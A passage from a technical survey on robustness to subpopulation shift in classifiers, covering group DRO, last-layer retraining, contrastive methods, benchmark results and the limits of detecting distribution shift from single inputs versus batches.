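On MultiNLI, equal sampling seems to have fitted the rarest group but made the fit to the others worse. Sagawa and colleagues proved that when the loss is convex, some set of weights gives the same solution as group DRO. They also constructed a non-convex example in which no set of weights gives that solution, and neural networks have non-convex losses. Zhai concludes more broadly that heuristics such as reweighting usually do not work as expected under distribution shift. The two image datasets are exceptions to this, at least with well-chosen regularisation.

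If the training data have no group labels, the developer can guess which examples belong to rare groups. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a first model, treats the training examples it misclassifies as likely members of rare groups, and gives them extra weight when training a second model. JTT still uses group labels on a validation set to choose its settings.

### Retraining the last layer

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) proposed a cheaper method, deep feature reweighting (DFR):

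1. Train a network on the average loss, as usual.
2. Freeze the encoder and discard the last linear layer.
3. Take held-out images with equal numbers from every group and fit a new linear layer to their embeddings.

The method assumes that the encoder has learned features of both the bird and the background, and that the old last layer relied too heavily on the background. The methods so far need different group labels:

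| Method | Labels on training data | Labels on held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | none | none |
| Equal sampling, group DRO | every example | to choose settings |
| JTT | none | to choose settings |
| DFR | none | to retrain the last layer and choose settings |

Researchers later found that retraining the last layer on held-out data could help even when that data looked as unbalanced as the training set. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) did not find support for its initial hypothesis, class collapse, because the classes did not collapse within the usual training time on four benchmarks. Under that hypothesis, training images would shrink to class averages dominated by common groups, biasing a last layer fitted to them, and fresh images that had not collapsed could correct the bias.

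Group balance was the better explanation. Retraining did not help when the held-out data had the same group balance as the training data, but it helped a lot when the held-out data was better balanced. Some variants create this balance indirectly. Automatic feature reweighting weights each held-out example in proportion to $e^{-\gamma \hat p}$, where $\hat p$ is the probability that the first model gave the correct label. With $\gamma = 4$, an example at $\hat p = 0.1$ gets 30 times the weight of one at 0.95. Difficult examples like this often come from rare groups, so those groups gain weight.

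### Benchmarks and a comparison of 20 methods

Waterbirds and CelebA are the most common image benchmarks. For text, many studies use CivilComments from WILDS, a benchmark collection that covers both domain generalisation and subpopulation shift. The task is to recognise toxic online comments, and the groups depend on which of eight demographic identities a comment mentions. Hill and colleagues note that some studies merge the eight into a single attribute, so CivilComments results are not always comparable across studies.

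The rarest test groups contain few images. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) lists 642 waterbirds on land and 180 blond men. At an accuracy of 89%, the standard deviation from sampling alone is 1.2 points for the waterbirds and 2.3 points for the blond men, so a two-point lead on CelebA may reflect a difference of about four photographs.

In *Change is Hard*, Yang and colleagues compared 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, training over 10,000 models. They gave every method the same tuning budget of 16 random settings. Their main comparison used no group labels at all, so methods that need groups had to use the classes instead. Some of the worst-group accuracies were:

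| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Average of 12 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Average loss | 69.1 | 57.6 | 63.2 | 41.7 | 59.9 |
| JTT | 71.2 | 48.3 | 51.0 | 60.4 | 60.1 |
| Resampling | 70.0 | 74.1 | 61.0 | 74.3 | 64.3 |
| Group DRO | 73.1 | 68.3 | 61.5 | 74.7 | 64.5 |
| DFR | 89.0 | 73.7 | 64.4 | 75.8 | 66.2 |

DFR's lead on Waterbirds is probably due largely to the validation set, where balancing the classes also balances the groups. That set has 133 waterbirds on each background and almost equal numbers of landbirds on each. The same is not true of CelebA's validation set, which has 182 blond men and 2,874 blond women.

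The methods helped with spurious correlations and class imbalance but did little for attribute imbalance, and on attribute generalisation they were no better than standard training. To find out why, Yang and colleagues balanced the training data for the encoder and the last layer separately. Balancing the last layer's data improved worst-group accuracy by 8.1% under spurious correlations and 11.9% under class imbalance. Under attribute imbalance it had no effect, but balancing the encoder's data gave a 1.1% improvement. Retraining the last layer is therefore sufficient only when the encoder already has the right features.

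Worst-group accuracy also depends heavily on how the developer chooses among trained models. Choosing by average validation accuracy lowered it by 15.0 points compared with a perfect choice. Choosing by the accuracy of the worst class, which needs no group labels, lowered it by only 1.8 points.

Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. A model that detects 60 of them with 20 false alarms is 60% accurate on its worst class, the patients with the disease, and 75% of its alarms are correct. A model that detects 90 with 180 false alarms is 80% accurate on its worst class, which is now the healthy patients, but only a third of its alarms are correct.

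### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work tests the assumptions behind these methods. One is that the training labels are correct. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, point out that a mislabelled image also produces a large loss, so methods such as JTT give it extra weight along with the rare groups. Their alternative, POTER, does not use losses to find rare groups:

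1. It builds a reference set from validation images with known groups, giving most weight to the rare ones.
2. It calculates the cheapest way to turn the training set into the reference set by moving weight between images with similar embeddings. Weight may move only within a class, since a landbird over water can resemble a waterbird over water.
3. The calculation gives each training image a number $f_i$, which is high if extra weight on that image would make the two sets harder to match. The image's training weight is proportional to $e^{-f_i/\tau}$, where $\tau$ controls how uneven the weights are.
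4. A single round of standard training uses these weights.

Jo and colleagues report the highest worst-group accuracy on standard benchmarks and a larger advantage when labels are noisy, including when the errors are concentrated in rare groups. But the method depends on a validation set with correct labels and known groups.

Another assumption is that each $P_g$ stays fixed. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports tests in which the makeup of the rare group changed, such as by using a different mix of species among the rare Waterbirds images. On CelebA, the worst-group accuracy of PDE, a leading method, fell by about 34.7%. A high score on the standard test set therefore does not guarantee the same accuracy on new members of the group.

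Methods that protect against a change in the mix of groups can lose little accuracy when the mix stays the same. *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (2026) compares ways of combining several models as the test mix moves away from the training mix. With no shift, minimising the average loss gave 78.5% accuracy, distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) 77.5% and the paper's method 77.6%. At the largest shift, minimising the average loss gave 67.1%, DRO 69.9% and the paper's method 72.0%.

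A developer without labels for the new data may not notice a drop in accuracy. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tests algorithms that predict a model's accuracy on unlabelled data, and finds that they fail on subpopulation shifts with strong spurious correlations. Their predictions are much better on subpopulations without such correlations, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79.

### BREEDS and subclasses absent from training

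*BREEDS* (2020) uses "subpopulation shift" in a wider sense. Its benchmarks group ImageNet classes into broader ones, and models train on some subclasses of each broader class and are tested on others. A model might learn "dog" from some breeds and then have to label other breeds as dogs. In the mixture notation, some groups have $p_g = 0$ and $q_g > 0$, so worst-group accuracy on the training groups guarantees nothing about accuracy on the test groups. Yang and colleagues call this attribute generalisation, and under Zhai's definition it is domain generalisation if the new breeds lie outside the training distribution's support.

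The labels still apply to the new subclasses, and BREEDS found that the shift did not significantly affect human performance. Models, however, still had "a long way to go", even with methods meant to make them robust. Yang and colleagues also found that models did poorly on Living17, a BREEDS benchmark with 17 classes of living things. Standard training reached a worst-group accuracy of 27.7%, and the best method in their main comparison reached 33.1%. Reweighting cannot help much because the training data has no examples of the new subclasses.

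### Unlabelled subgroups under supervised contrastive training

SupCon rewards a network for ignoring differences within a class, including those between unlabeled subgroups. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The Details Matter*, measured the effect by training on broad labels and then fitting a linear layer to predict the finer ones. When the broad labels for CIFAR-10 were "animal" and "vehicle", the linear layer reached 52.5% accuracy on the ten original classes with SupCon embeddings, compared with 71.7% with embeddings from SimCLR, which uses no labels. With CIFAR-100's 20 broad classes, the two methods were almost equal, at 62.4% and 62.0%. SupCon therefore loses the most detail when a few labels cover very varied images, as in the two-class bird dataset.

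To preserve subgroups, Fu and colleagues combined a loss close to SupCon with a second term that spreads out the images of a class:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attract}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{repel}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{repel}} = -\log\frac{e^{s_{ii'}/\tau}}{\sum_{p\in P(i)} e^{s_{ip}/\tau}} .$$

Here $i'$ is the other view of image $i$, and the remaining symbols are as in the SupCon formula. The second term is low when an image is closer to its other view than to the rest of its class. The new loss raised accuracy on the ten CIFAR-10 classes from 52.5% to 76.1%.

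It also arranged subgroups differently according to their size. Fu and colleagues explain this with an encoder trained on a random sample of the data. A subgroup that makes up 1% of the data will almost certainly appear in a sample of 1,000 images, but one that makes up 0.1% will be missing from 37% of such samples. When a subgroup is missing, no training example determines where its images go, so they can land far from the common subgroups. In an experiment with CIFAR-100 subclasses of 50 to 500 images, a two-dimensional map of the embeddings showed tight clusters for the largest subclasses and scattered points for the smallest. This evidence is visual, and the map may distort distances.

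Fu and colleagues then used the embeddings to find hidden groups. They clustered the embeddings, treated the clusters as group labels and ran group DRO, so the results below are not the accuracy of contrastive training alone. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Balanced*, followed the same procedure with a further change to the embeddings. The last two rows come from their paper:

| Source of the groups | Waterbirds worst group | CelebA worst group |
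|---|---:|---:|
| Clusters from cross-entropy | 88.4 | 55.0 |
| Clusters from SupCon | 86.5 | 66.1 |
| Clusters from the altered loss | 89.0 | 67.8 |
| Clusters from the altered loss and an autoencoder | 88.6 | 89.4 |
| True group labels | 90.7 | 88.9 |

Chen and colleagues argue that spreading images out is not enough. If the encoder can produce any arrangement, swapping the positions of two images in the same class leaves the loss unchanged, so a subgroup could end up scattered across its class. They therefore added an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short vector and reconstructs the image from it, and appended this vector to the embedding. Similar images tend to get similar vectors, which helps keep a subgroup together.

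The reason for the large gain on CelebA is unclear. Worst-group accuracy rose by more than 21 points with the autoencoder, even though the clusters matched the true groups equally well without it, with an F1 score (a measure of agreement) of 24.8 in both cases. Chen and colleagues also found that identifying the groups more accurately did not always coincide with higher worst-group accuracy, and they call for more research on the connection.

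### Choosing pairs that weaken the shortcut

SupCon pulls all training images of a class together, so it might seem to remove the influence of the background. But the network can do this for most waterbirds by recognising water and then memorise the few exceptions. Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-N-Contrast*, designed a method that makes the background useless for lowering the contrastive loss. It works in two stages:

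1. A first network trains on the average loss, with regularisation that keeps it from memorising the training set. Its predictions mostly follow the shortcut, so on Waterbirds they match the background 94.7% of the time.
2. A second network trains on a mixture of SupCon and cross-entropy. An anchor's positives have the same label but a different first-stage prediction. Its negatives have a different label but the same first-stage prediction.

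For a waterbird over water, most positives are therefore waterbirds on land, and most negatives are landbirds over water. The background differs between the anchor and its positives and is the same for its negatives, so the network has to use the bird. Like JTT, the method needs group labels only for choosing its settings. The worst-group accuracies were:

| Dataset | Average loss | JTT | Correct-N-Contrast | Group DRO |
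|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | 62.6 | 83.8 | 88.5 | 89.9 |
| CelebA | 47.7 | 81.5 | 88.8 | 88.9 |
| CivilComments | 58.6 | 69.3 | 68.9 | 69.8 |

On the image datasets, the method's worst-group accuracy was close to that of group DRO, without needing group labels for the training data. On CivilComments, its worst-group accuracy was about the same as JTT's, but its average accuracy was 81.7%, compared with 91.1% for JTT and 92.1% for standard training.

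Zhang and colleagues also varied how the second stage chose its pairs:

| Positives | Negatives | Waterbirds worst group | CelebA worst group |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| same label | different label | 62.3 | 61.5 |
| same label, different prediction | different label | 82.2 | 79.2 |
| same label, different prediction | same prediction | 86.1 | 75.0 |
| same label, different prediction | different label, same prediction | 88.5 | 88.8 |

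The first row is the standard SupCon choice of pairs. On Waterbirds, it did no better than training on the average loss, and the researchers estimated that its embeddings contained more than 200 times as much information about the background as those in the last row. The choice of pairs therefore accounts for almost all of the improvement on Waterbirds.

Zhang and colleagues support the approach with a bound on how far a class's worst-group loss can exceed its average loss. The bound grows with the average distance between embeddings of different groups in the class, plus a term of

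$$C_2\sqrt{\frac{8\log(m_y/\delta)}{n_g}},$$

where $C_2$ is the largest possible loss, $m_y$ is the number of groups in the class, $n_g$ is the size of the smallest group and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. For the 56 waterbirds on land and $\delta = 0.05$, this term alone is 73% of the largest possible loss. The bound gives a reason to bring the groups together, but it is too loose to guarantee good accuracy on a group this small.

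Correct-N-Contrast merges the groups within a class, while Fu and colleagues try to keep them apart. The two aims are compatible because the embeddings have different uses. Fu and colleagues need the groups to be distinguishable so that group DRO can protect them in a later stage. Correct-N-Contrast uses its embeddings for the final classification, where the background is a distraction.

Correct-N-Contrast also depends on the first network's mistakes being informative. On a version of MNIST where colour was the shortcut, Zhang and colleagues started from the true colours and replaced a growing share at random. With a quarter replaced, Correct-N-Contrast's worst-group accuracy fell from 80.6% to 53.2%, and JTT's fell from 78.4% to 43.6%.

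## Why detection and accuracy under shift are set up as separate problems

A bird classifier should label waterbirds on land correctly and flag frogs as not being birds, but most researchers define, train and measure the two abilities separately. They do this partly because the problems differ and partly out of habit in two research communities.

### The two problems side by side

| | Detecting unseen classes | Accuracy under subpopulation shift |
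|---|---|---|
| What changes | Classes absent from training appear | Known groups become more or less common |
| Does the input have a correct label on the list? | No | Yes |
| Desired output | A flag, and no label | The correct label |
| Information in training | Labelled known classes, usually no unseen examples | Examples of every group, sometimes with group labels |
| Usual measures | AUROC, AUPR, FPR95 | Worst-group accuracy |
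| Common benchmarks | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, ImageNet against NINCO | Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments |

The list of labels determines whether a picture belongs to the detection problem or the accuracy problem. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), a survey of distribution shifts, points out that no dataset can cover every subclass, such as every breed of dog. A photograph of a missing breed shows an unseen class if the labels are breeds, but an unseen subclass of a known class if the labels are "dog" and "cat".

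The measures also reward different behaviour. A detector can reject every example from a rare group and still have an excellent AUROC, but worst-group accuracy requires a prediction for every example.

### Reasons of principle and habits of research

In their survey of OOD detection, Yang and colleagues base the division on labels. Researchers use covariate shift to test whether a model generalises, whereas under semantic shift the model should not predict. Ming, Yin and Li (2021) make the same distinction in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, writing that work on covariate shift aims at accurate classification into the known classes and "should not be confused with OOD detection task".

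The two problems also differ in principle because training provides different information about each. Reweighting and group DRO can give more weight to 56 training images of waterbirds on land. If the training set has no frogs, there are no frog examples to reweight, so a detector's builder has to rely on assumptions about where unseen inputs will fall in the embedding space.

These reasons explain why the two tasks need different outputs and methods, but not why so few studies measure both on the same model. Yang and colleagues write that a classifier in the open world should be robust to covariate shift and also detect semantic shift, and that existing work pursues the two goals "independently".

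Much of this separation looks like habit. Detection benchmarks pair whole datasets and average over all known images, which hides a high rate of false alarms in one small group. Group benchmarks contain no unseen classes. Yang and colleagues also limit their survey to single anomalous inputs, citing the popularity of that setting in practice. They leave out collective anomalies, which they associate with data mining. A collective anomaly is a set of inputs that is unusual as a whole, such as a changed mix of birds.

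Some researchers who work on both problems still treat them separately. *Towards Reliable Foundation Models in the Open World* (Ming, 2024) covers detection and generalisation in different chapters. The methods in both chapters arrange embeddings on a sphere, so the separation is not due to the geometry.

### A limit on what single inputs can reveal

The separation also has a mathematical reason. Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2022) argued in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that subgroup shifts in medical images escape OOD detection. Their longer study, *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (2023), explains that the subgroups lie within the support of the original distribution, so no single image from them is atypical.

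A short calculation makes this more exact. Suppose we ask a detector to flag inputs from the new mix $Q$ and accept inputs from the old mix $P$. Only the group weights have changed, from $p_g$ to $q_g$. With $P(x)$, $Q(x)$ and $P_g(x)$ as densities, the ratio of new to old density at any input is

$$\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)} = \frac{\sum_g q_g P_g(x)}{\sum_g p_g P_g(x)} \le r, \qquad r = \max_g \frac{q_g}{p_g}.$$

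No input can become more than $r$ times as common as before. Let $A$ be the set of inputs that the detector flags, $f = P(A)$ its false alarm rate and $h = Q(A)$ its hit rate. Adding up the densities over $A$ gives

$$h \le r f .$$

If a group grows from 5% to 50% of the inputs while the rest shrink in proportion, $r$ is 10. A detector with a 5% false alarm rate can then flag at most 50% of the inputs from the new mix. To reach this limit, it must flag every member of the group that grew and nothing else, which is possible only if the groups do not overlap. The best possible AUROC for telling the two mixes apart is 72.5%.

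This detector would be badly suited to a bird classifier. Every picture it flags belongs to one of the classifier's known classes, and the pictures come from the group where accuracy most needs to improve.

When the group starts out very rare, $r$ is so large that the first limit says little. A second one then helps:

$$h - f \le \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_g |q_g - p_g| .$$

If waterbirds on land rise from 1.2% of the pictures to 25%, $r$ is about 21. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the first limit would then allow a hit rate of 100%, and the second would allow about 29%.

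Neither limit applies to frogs. Their density under $P$ is zero, so the ratio has no upper bound, and a detector could in principle flag every frog with no false alarms. The limits also don't apply if the groups themselves change, for instance if the waterbirds in a new region belong to species absent from the training set.

### Why the number of alarms can still rise

The limits show how much a detector's alarm rate could change when the mix of groups changes. The actual change depends on how similar its alarm rates are across the groups, as in the earlier threshold example.

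Suppose a detector flags 3% of a common group and 43% of a rare one. At shares of 95% and 5%, it flags

$$0.95 \times 3\% + 0.05 \times 43\% = 5\%$$

of all inputs, exactly as its builder intended. At equal shares it flags 23%. Every one of these alarms is false, because all the inputs belong to known classes. A detector that flagged 5% of each group would still flag 5% of all inputs after the change.

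This qualifies the argument from support, because an image can lie within the support of the training data but in a sparsely populated part of it, where a nearest-neighbour or Mahalanobis score will be high. After a subgroup shift, a detector may therefore flag many images as out-of-distribution, even though it can't separate the new mix of subgroups from the old.

The extra alarms can make the classifier look better than it is. The classifier in the earlier example is 98% accurate on the common group and 60% accurate on the rare one. Suppose that within each group the detector flags right and wrong answers equally often. Out of 100 pictures split equally between the two groups, the system accepts 77 and labels about 65 of them correctly. Its accuracy on accepted pictures is 84%, up from 79% without the detector, but it gives 14 fewer correct answers, mostly for the rare group.

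An operator who sees the alarm rate climb to 23% can't tell what caused it. After training on CIFAR-100, CIDER caught 53% of unseen inputs on average. A detector with that catch rate would also produce a 23% alarm rate if the mix of birds stayed the same and frogs made up 37.5% of the inputs.

### Rare classes mistaken for unseen ones

Real detectors seem to treat rare groups this unevenly, at least when the groups are whole classes. In *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-18 networks on the full CIFAR-10 training set and on a long-tailed version, in which the most common class (airplanes) has 100 times as many images as the rarest (trucks). They tested six detection methods on six sets of unseen images. Here, FPR95 is the share of known images that the detector flags at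 the threshold where it catches 95% of unseen ones.

| Method | AUROC: balanced | AUROC: long-tailed | FPR95: balanced | FPR95: long-tailed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Highest class probability | 85.86 | 72.28 | 52.52 | 66.07 |
| Outlier exposure | 96.68 | 89.92 | 14.59 | 34.80 |
| NTOM | 96.92 | 92.89 | 14.95 | 29.03 |

NTOM puts all training outliers into one extra class and focuses on the most informative ones. It was the best of the six methods on long-tailed data, but it still flagged about twice as many known images as before.

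The known test images were the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, which has equal numbers of every class. The class mix therefore changes between training and testing, with trucks going from about 0.4% of the training images to 10% of the test images.

Wang and colleagues attribute the false alarms to rare classes. In a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, horses and ships, which were rare in training, overlapped heavily with out-of-distribution images, while airplanes, automobiles and birds were clearly separated from them. With the balanced data, all the known classes were well separated from the out-of-distribution images. Wang and colleagues suggest that a network's predictions are uncertain for classes that were rare in training, just as they are for classes that were absent.

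The explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not rule out others. The long-tailed set has only about a quarter as many images in total, and classification accuracy with outlier exposure also fell from 92.8% to 73.3%. Some of the loss in detection may come from the network being worse overall.

Methods for unbalanced data did not solve the problem when Wang and colleagues combined three of them with outlier exposure. Reweighting the classes lowered AUROC from 89.9% to 89.3% and raised the share of known images flagged from 34.8% to 37.1%. The other two methods, which rescale the classifier's weights or adjust its outputs for class frequency, also lowered AUROC slightly.

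PASCL changes the supervised contrastive loss so that only images from rare classes serve as anchors. An anchor's positives are other images of its class, and its negatives are outliers and images from other rare classes. Outliers are not anchors because they come from many classes, so the loss should not pull them together. A second set of normalisation and output layers, fitted only to known images, handles classification.

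Over six runs on long-tailed CIFAR-10, PASCL averaged 91.0% AUROC and 77.1% accuracy, compared with 89.8% and 73.8% for outlier exposure. The gain in detection is small compared with the seven points lost to the long tail. With house numbers as the unseen images, adding ordinary SupCon to outlier exposure raised AUROC only from 95.1% to 95.3%, while PASCL reached 96.6%. The standard deviation between runs was around one point.

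### Backgrounds that pass for birds

Unseen inputs can also resemble known ones because they share a background. Ming, Yin and Li trained ResNet-18 networks on versions of Waterbirds in which 50%, 70% or 90% of the birds had their usual background. At 50%, the background gives no information about the bird.

They then tested two kinds of unseen image. The first, which they call spurious OOD, consisted of landscapes with water or land but no bird. The second consisted of indoor and outdoor scenes from other collections and of house numbers. The table gives the share of unseen images that the energy score accepted at a threshold that accepted 95% of known ones, averaged over four runs:

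| Unseen images | 50% usual background | 70% | 90% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Water and land without birds | 59.9 | 74.2 | 74.4 |
| Other scenes and house numbers | 19.2 | 37.4 | 51.3 |

The networks evidently used the background. On average, they labelled 94% of the water scenes "waterbird" and 81% of the land scenes "landbird".

The effect of the correlation is less certain for the landscapes, because results varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 12 points and were the same at 70% and 90% correlation. Even with no correlation in the training data, 60% of the landscapes were mistaken for birds, so the shared background must itself make them hard to detect.

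A simpler experiment with coloured digits gives a clearer result. The known classes were 0 and 1, and the unseen images were other digits on the same background colours. As Ming and colleagues strengthened the link between digit and colour in training, the share of unseen digits accepted as known rose from 5.4% to 30.5%.

They also proved that confident errors of this kind can exist under a simple model. Let $s$ be the strength of the background cue in an image with no bird, and $\beta$ the strength of the link between cue and label, which is the same in every training environment. With equally common classes, the classifier gives the label "waterbird" a probability of

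$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2\beta s}} .$$

For $\beta = 1$, a cue of strength 2.3 is enough for 99% confidence. The proof shows that such images are possible but not how often a camera would produce them.

Using the embedding instead of the classifier's outputs works well for detecting unrelated images, but not landscapes. With 70% usual backgrounds, the Mahalanobis score, which uses the embedding, accepted only 0.8% of the unrelated images, compared with 37.4% for the energy score, which uses the classifier's outputs. But the Mahalanobis score still accepted 69.4% of the landscapes. An empty lake has most of the features of a lake with a gull on it, while a house number differs from a bird photograph in many features.

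Embedding scores are particularly sensitive to superficial features. Anthony and colleagues compared 40 detection methods on seven benchmarks and varied the colour of artefacts such as ink marks. Changing the colour harmed feature-based methods more than methods based on the classifier's confidence.

Group DRO greatly improves worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA, but Ming and colleagues found that it improved detection only slightly. It might be expected to help more, by making the network rely less on the background. AUROC rose from 81.0% to 82.9% on the landscapes, and from 82.0% to 83.4% on a CelebA task where the known classes were grey and other hair and the unseen images showed bald men. Both gains are smaller than the standard deviation between runs.

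Rare groups and spurious backgrounds therefore cause problems in both tasks, but remedies designed for classification did little for detection in either study. This supports developing separate methods. There is still reason to test the two tasks together, because an ordinary detection benchmark would not reveal the trucks flagged as out-of-distribution or the lakes accepted as in-distribution.

### Testing a batch of inputs

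A change in the mix of subpopulations is detectable in a large enough set of inputs. A two-sample test compares batches of old and new inputs and estimates how likely a difference this large would be if both came from the same distribution.

Koch and colleagues tested several versions in their 2023 study. The most successful used a classifier:

1. They trained a network to tell images from the original mix from images in the new mix. This step needs no diagnoses, only the source of each image.
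2. They took $m$ fresh images from each source, $x_1,\dots,x_m$ and $y_1,\dots,y_m$, and compared the network's average outputs:

$$t = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m f(x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m f(y_i) .$$

3. They shuffled the images between the two sources many times and computed $t$ again each time. The test reports a shift if the real difference is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones.

Batches work because the random error in an average of $m$ outputs shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, while the difference between the two mixes stays the same.

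Even counting a detector's flags can serve as a crude test for shift in a batch. In the earlier example, the detector flags about 5 of 100 inputs from the old mix and 23 of 100 from the new one. A rule that reports a shift at ten or more flags per 100 inputs would falsely report one in about 3% of batches from the old mix, and would miss the new mix less than once in 1,000 batches. The rule would not work if the detector flagged both groups equally often.

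Koch and colleagues applied their test to 130,576 photographs of the retina from screening for diabetic eye disease. In each experiment, the new mix contained only one subgroup of the old one. The subgroup's original share gives the largest density ratio, and so the highest hit rate that any detector judging single images could reach with 5% false alarms:

| New mix | Original share | Limit for single images | Shift found, batches of 30 | Shift found, batches of 100 |
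|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Only images of lower quality | 40% | 12% | 73% | 100% |
| Only patients with other diseases | 10% | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| Only female patients | 60% | 8% | 28% | 78% |

When the shift was lower image quality, a detector could flag at most one in eight new images, but the batch test detected the shift every time when given 100 images.

Those 100 images are separate from the ones used to train the network in the first step, which came from a training set of about 78,000. With 1% of that training data, the test still detected the change in image quality in 72% of trials, while the detection rates for the other two types of test fell to 14% and 3%.

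In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) used less data from the new mix and reached a different ranking. They split each batch in half to train and test their classifier, which did badly with 100 images or fewer. Their best method needed no new training. It compared the distribution of each class probability from the ordinary image classifier between old and new images, correcting for multiple tests.

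Their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 also show that a mild change in the mix of classes is hard to detect. They removed 10%, 50% or all of the images of one class. Averaged over the three cases, the best method detected the shift in 7% of trials with 100 images, 40% with 1,000 and 70% with 10,000. When they instead rotated, moved and enlarged images by a medium amount, it detected the shift in 67% of trials with 100 images.

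The size of the change explains much of this. Removing a tenth of the images in one of ten equal classes lowers that class's share from 10% to 9.1%. Even with the true label of every image, a test would need roughly 8,500 images to detect this drop 80% of the time. Removing the whole class should be easy to detect, because a batch of 100 images from the original mix would lack that class only about once in 38,000 batches.

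Batch tests cannot replace a detector for single inputs. Rabanser and colleagues say their method can't decide whether a given sample is in- or out-of-distribution. They also found it hard to detect a shift that affected only 10% of a batch, and suggest that outlier detection may suit such cases better. For example, a detector is the right tool for finding a few frogs among thousands of birds, and a batch test is the right tool for detecting a general move from water to land.

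### Estimating the new class proportions

If only the class proportions have changed, a classifier's predictions can reveal the new ones. This case is called label shift, and it requires that images within each class keep the same distribution. Rabanser and colleagues build on an earlier method for it, black box shift detection, which needs nothing from the classifier except its predictions and its confusion matrix. Entry $C_{ij}$ of that matrix is the probability that the classifier predicts class $i$ when the true class is $j$. The share of new inputs that it assigns to class $i$ is then

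$$\mu_i = \sum_j C_{ij}\,q_j ,$$

where $q_j$ is the new share of class $j$. If the matrix has an inverse, the observed shares $\mu$ determine $q$.

Suppose the bird classifier labels 96% of waterbirds and 4% of landbirds "waterbird". Let $q$ be the fraction of new pictures that show waterbirds. If the classifier labels half of the new pictures "waterbird", then $0.96q + 0.04(1-q) = 0.5$, so $q = 0.5$.

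The estimate goes wrong if the backgrounds change as well, because the matrix came from the old mix of backgrounds and no longer describes the classifier's errors. Suppose waterbirds are again half of the pictures, but half of the waterbirds now stand on land, where the classifier recognises only 60% of them, compared with 98% on water. It then recognises 79% of all waterbirds and labels 41.5% of the pictures "waterbird". The same equation puts the share of waterbirds at 41%, when the true share is 50%.

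### Why detecting the change does not restore accuracy

A test that detects a new mix of subpopulations does not change the classifier. A developer who knows the classifier's accuracy on each group and each group's new share of the data can predict its overall accuracy. Raising that accuracy requires better performance on the weaker group, through group robustness methods or new data.

Label shift is a partial exception, because a developer who knows the new class proportions can correct the classifier's probabilities. The correction multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of its new share to its old one, then rescales the results to add up to one. In Waterbirds, 23% of training images show waterbirds. If their share rises to 50%, the correction raises a 30% probability of "waterbird" to 59%, which changes the predicted label. But a waterbird on land with a probability of 5% rises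 only to 15% and is still misclassified, because the correction can't undo the network's reliance on the background.

Some shifts also require no correction. In the retinal study, the classifier correctly graded 86.8% of all test images, 87.9% of those from female patients, and 81.0% of those from Indian patients. If a clinic treated only women, the batch test would detect a shift even though the classifier would be slightly more accurate than before. The test result alone does not distinguish this harmless shift from a harmful one, such as a change to only Indian patients.

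Checking whether a shift has hurt accuracy requires some labels from the new data. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the images that a classifier most confidently identifies as coming from the new data rather than the old, then checking the original model's accuracy on them. In their experiments, this required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images. Under subpopulation shift, the selected images should come mainly from the group that grew, so the measured accuracy would be closer to that group's accuracy than to the overall accuracy.

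Koch and colleagues propose a similar sequence for medical products, in which a positive test triggers an alert and the manufacturer then investigates the cause. *TRIAGE*, a review of how to evaluate clinical AI, recommends monitoring each subgroup as well as the total, because a stable total can hide a decline in a vulnerable group. If accuracy falls from 60% to 40% in a group that makes up 5% of patients, overall accuracy falls by only one percentage point.

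## Whether one model can both detect and generalise

Several studies measure both detection and generalisation on the same network, but they define generalisation differently. Most measure accuracy on noisy or restyled images of known classes, and one measures how useful the embeddings are for learning new classes. Neither is worst-group accuracy, so the findings may not carry over to subpopulation shift.

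### Full-spectrum detection

Full-spectrum detection counts altered images of known classes as in-distribution, so generalisation here means accepting them and labelling them correctly. In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues add three collections to the ordinary ImageNet test images:

- 10,000 images from ImageNet-C, which has 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths
- ImageNet-R, which shows 200 of the classes in other styles
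- ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of photographs of the same 1,000 classes

The unseen classes stay the same. On ImageNet-1K, the softmax score's near-OOD AUROC fell from 76.02% to 60.79%, and its far-OOD AUROC from 85.23% to 72.32%. Most other detectors also lost more than ten points on near-OOD images.

These averages understate the problem, because the known images include about 45,000 ordinary ones as well as about 50,000 altered ones. The AUROC for the whole set is the weighted average of the values for its two parts, so the AUROC for the altered images alone is about 47%. The softmax score therefore rated an altered picture of a known class as more unusual than a near-OOD picture slightly more than half the time.

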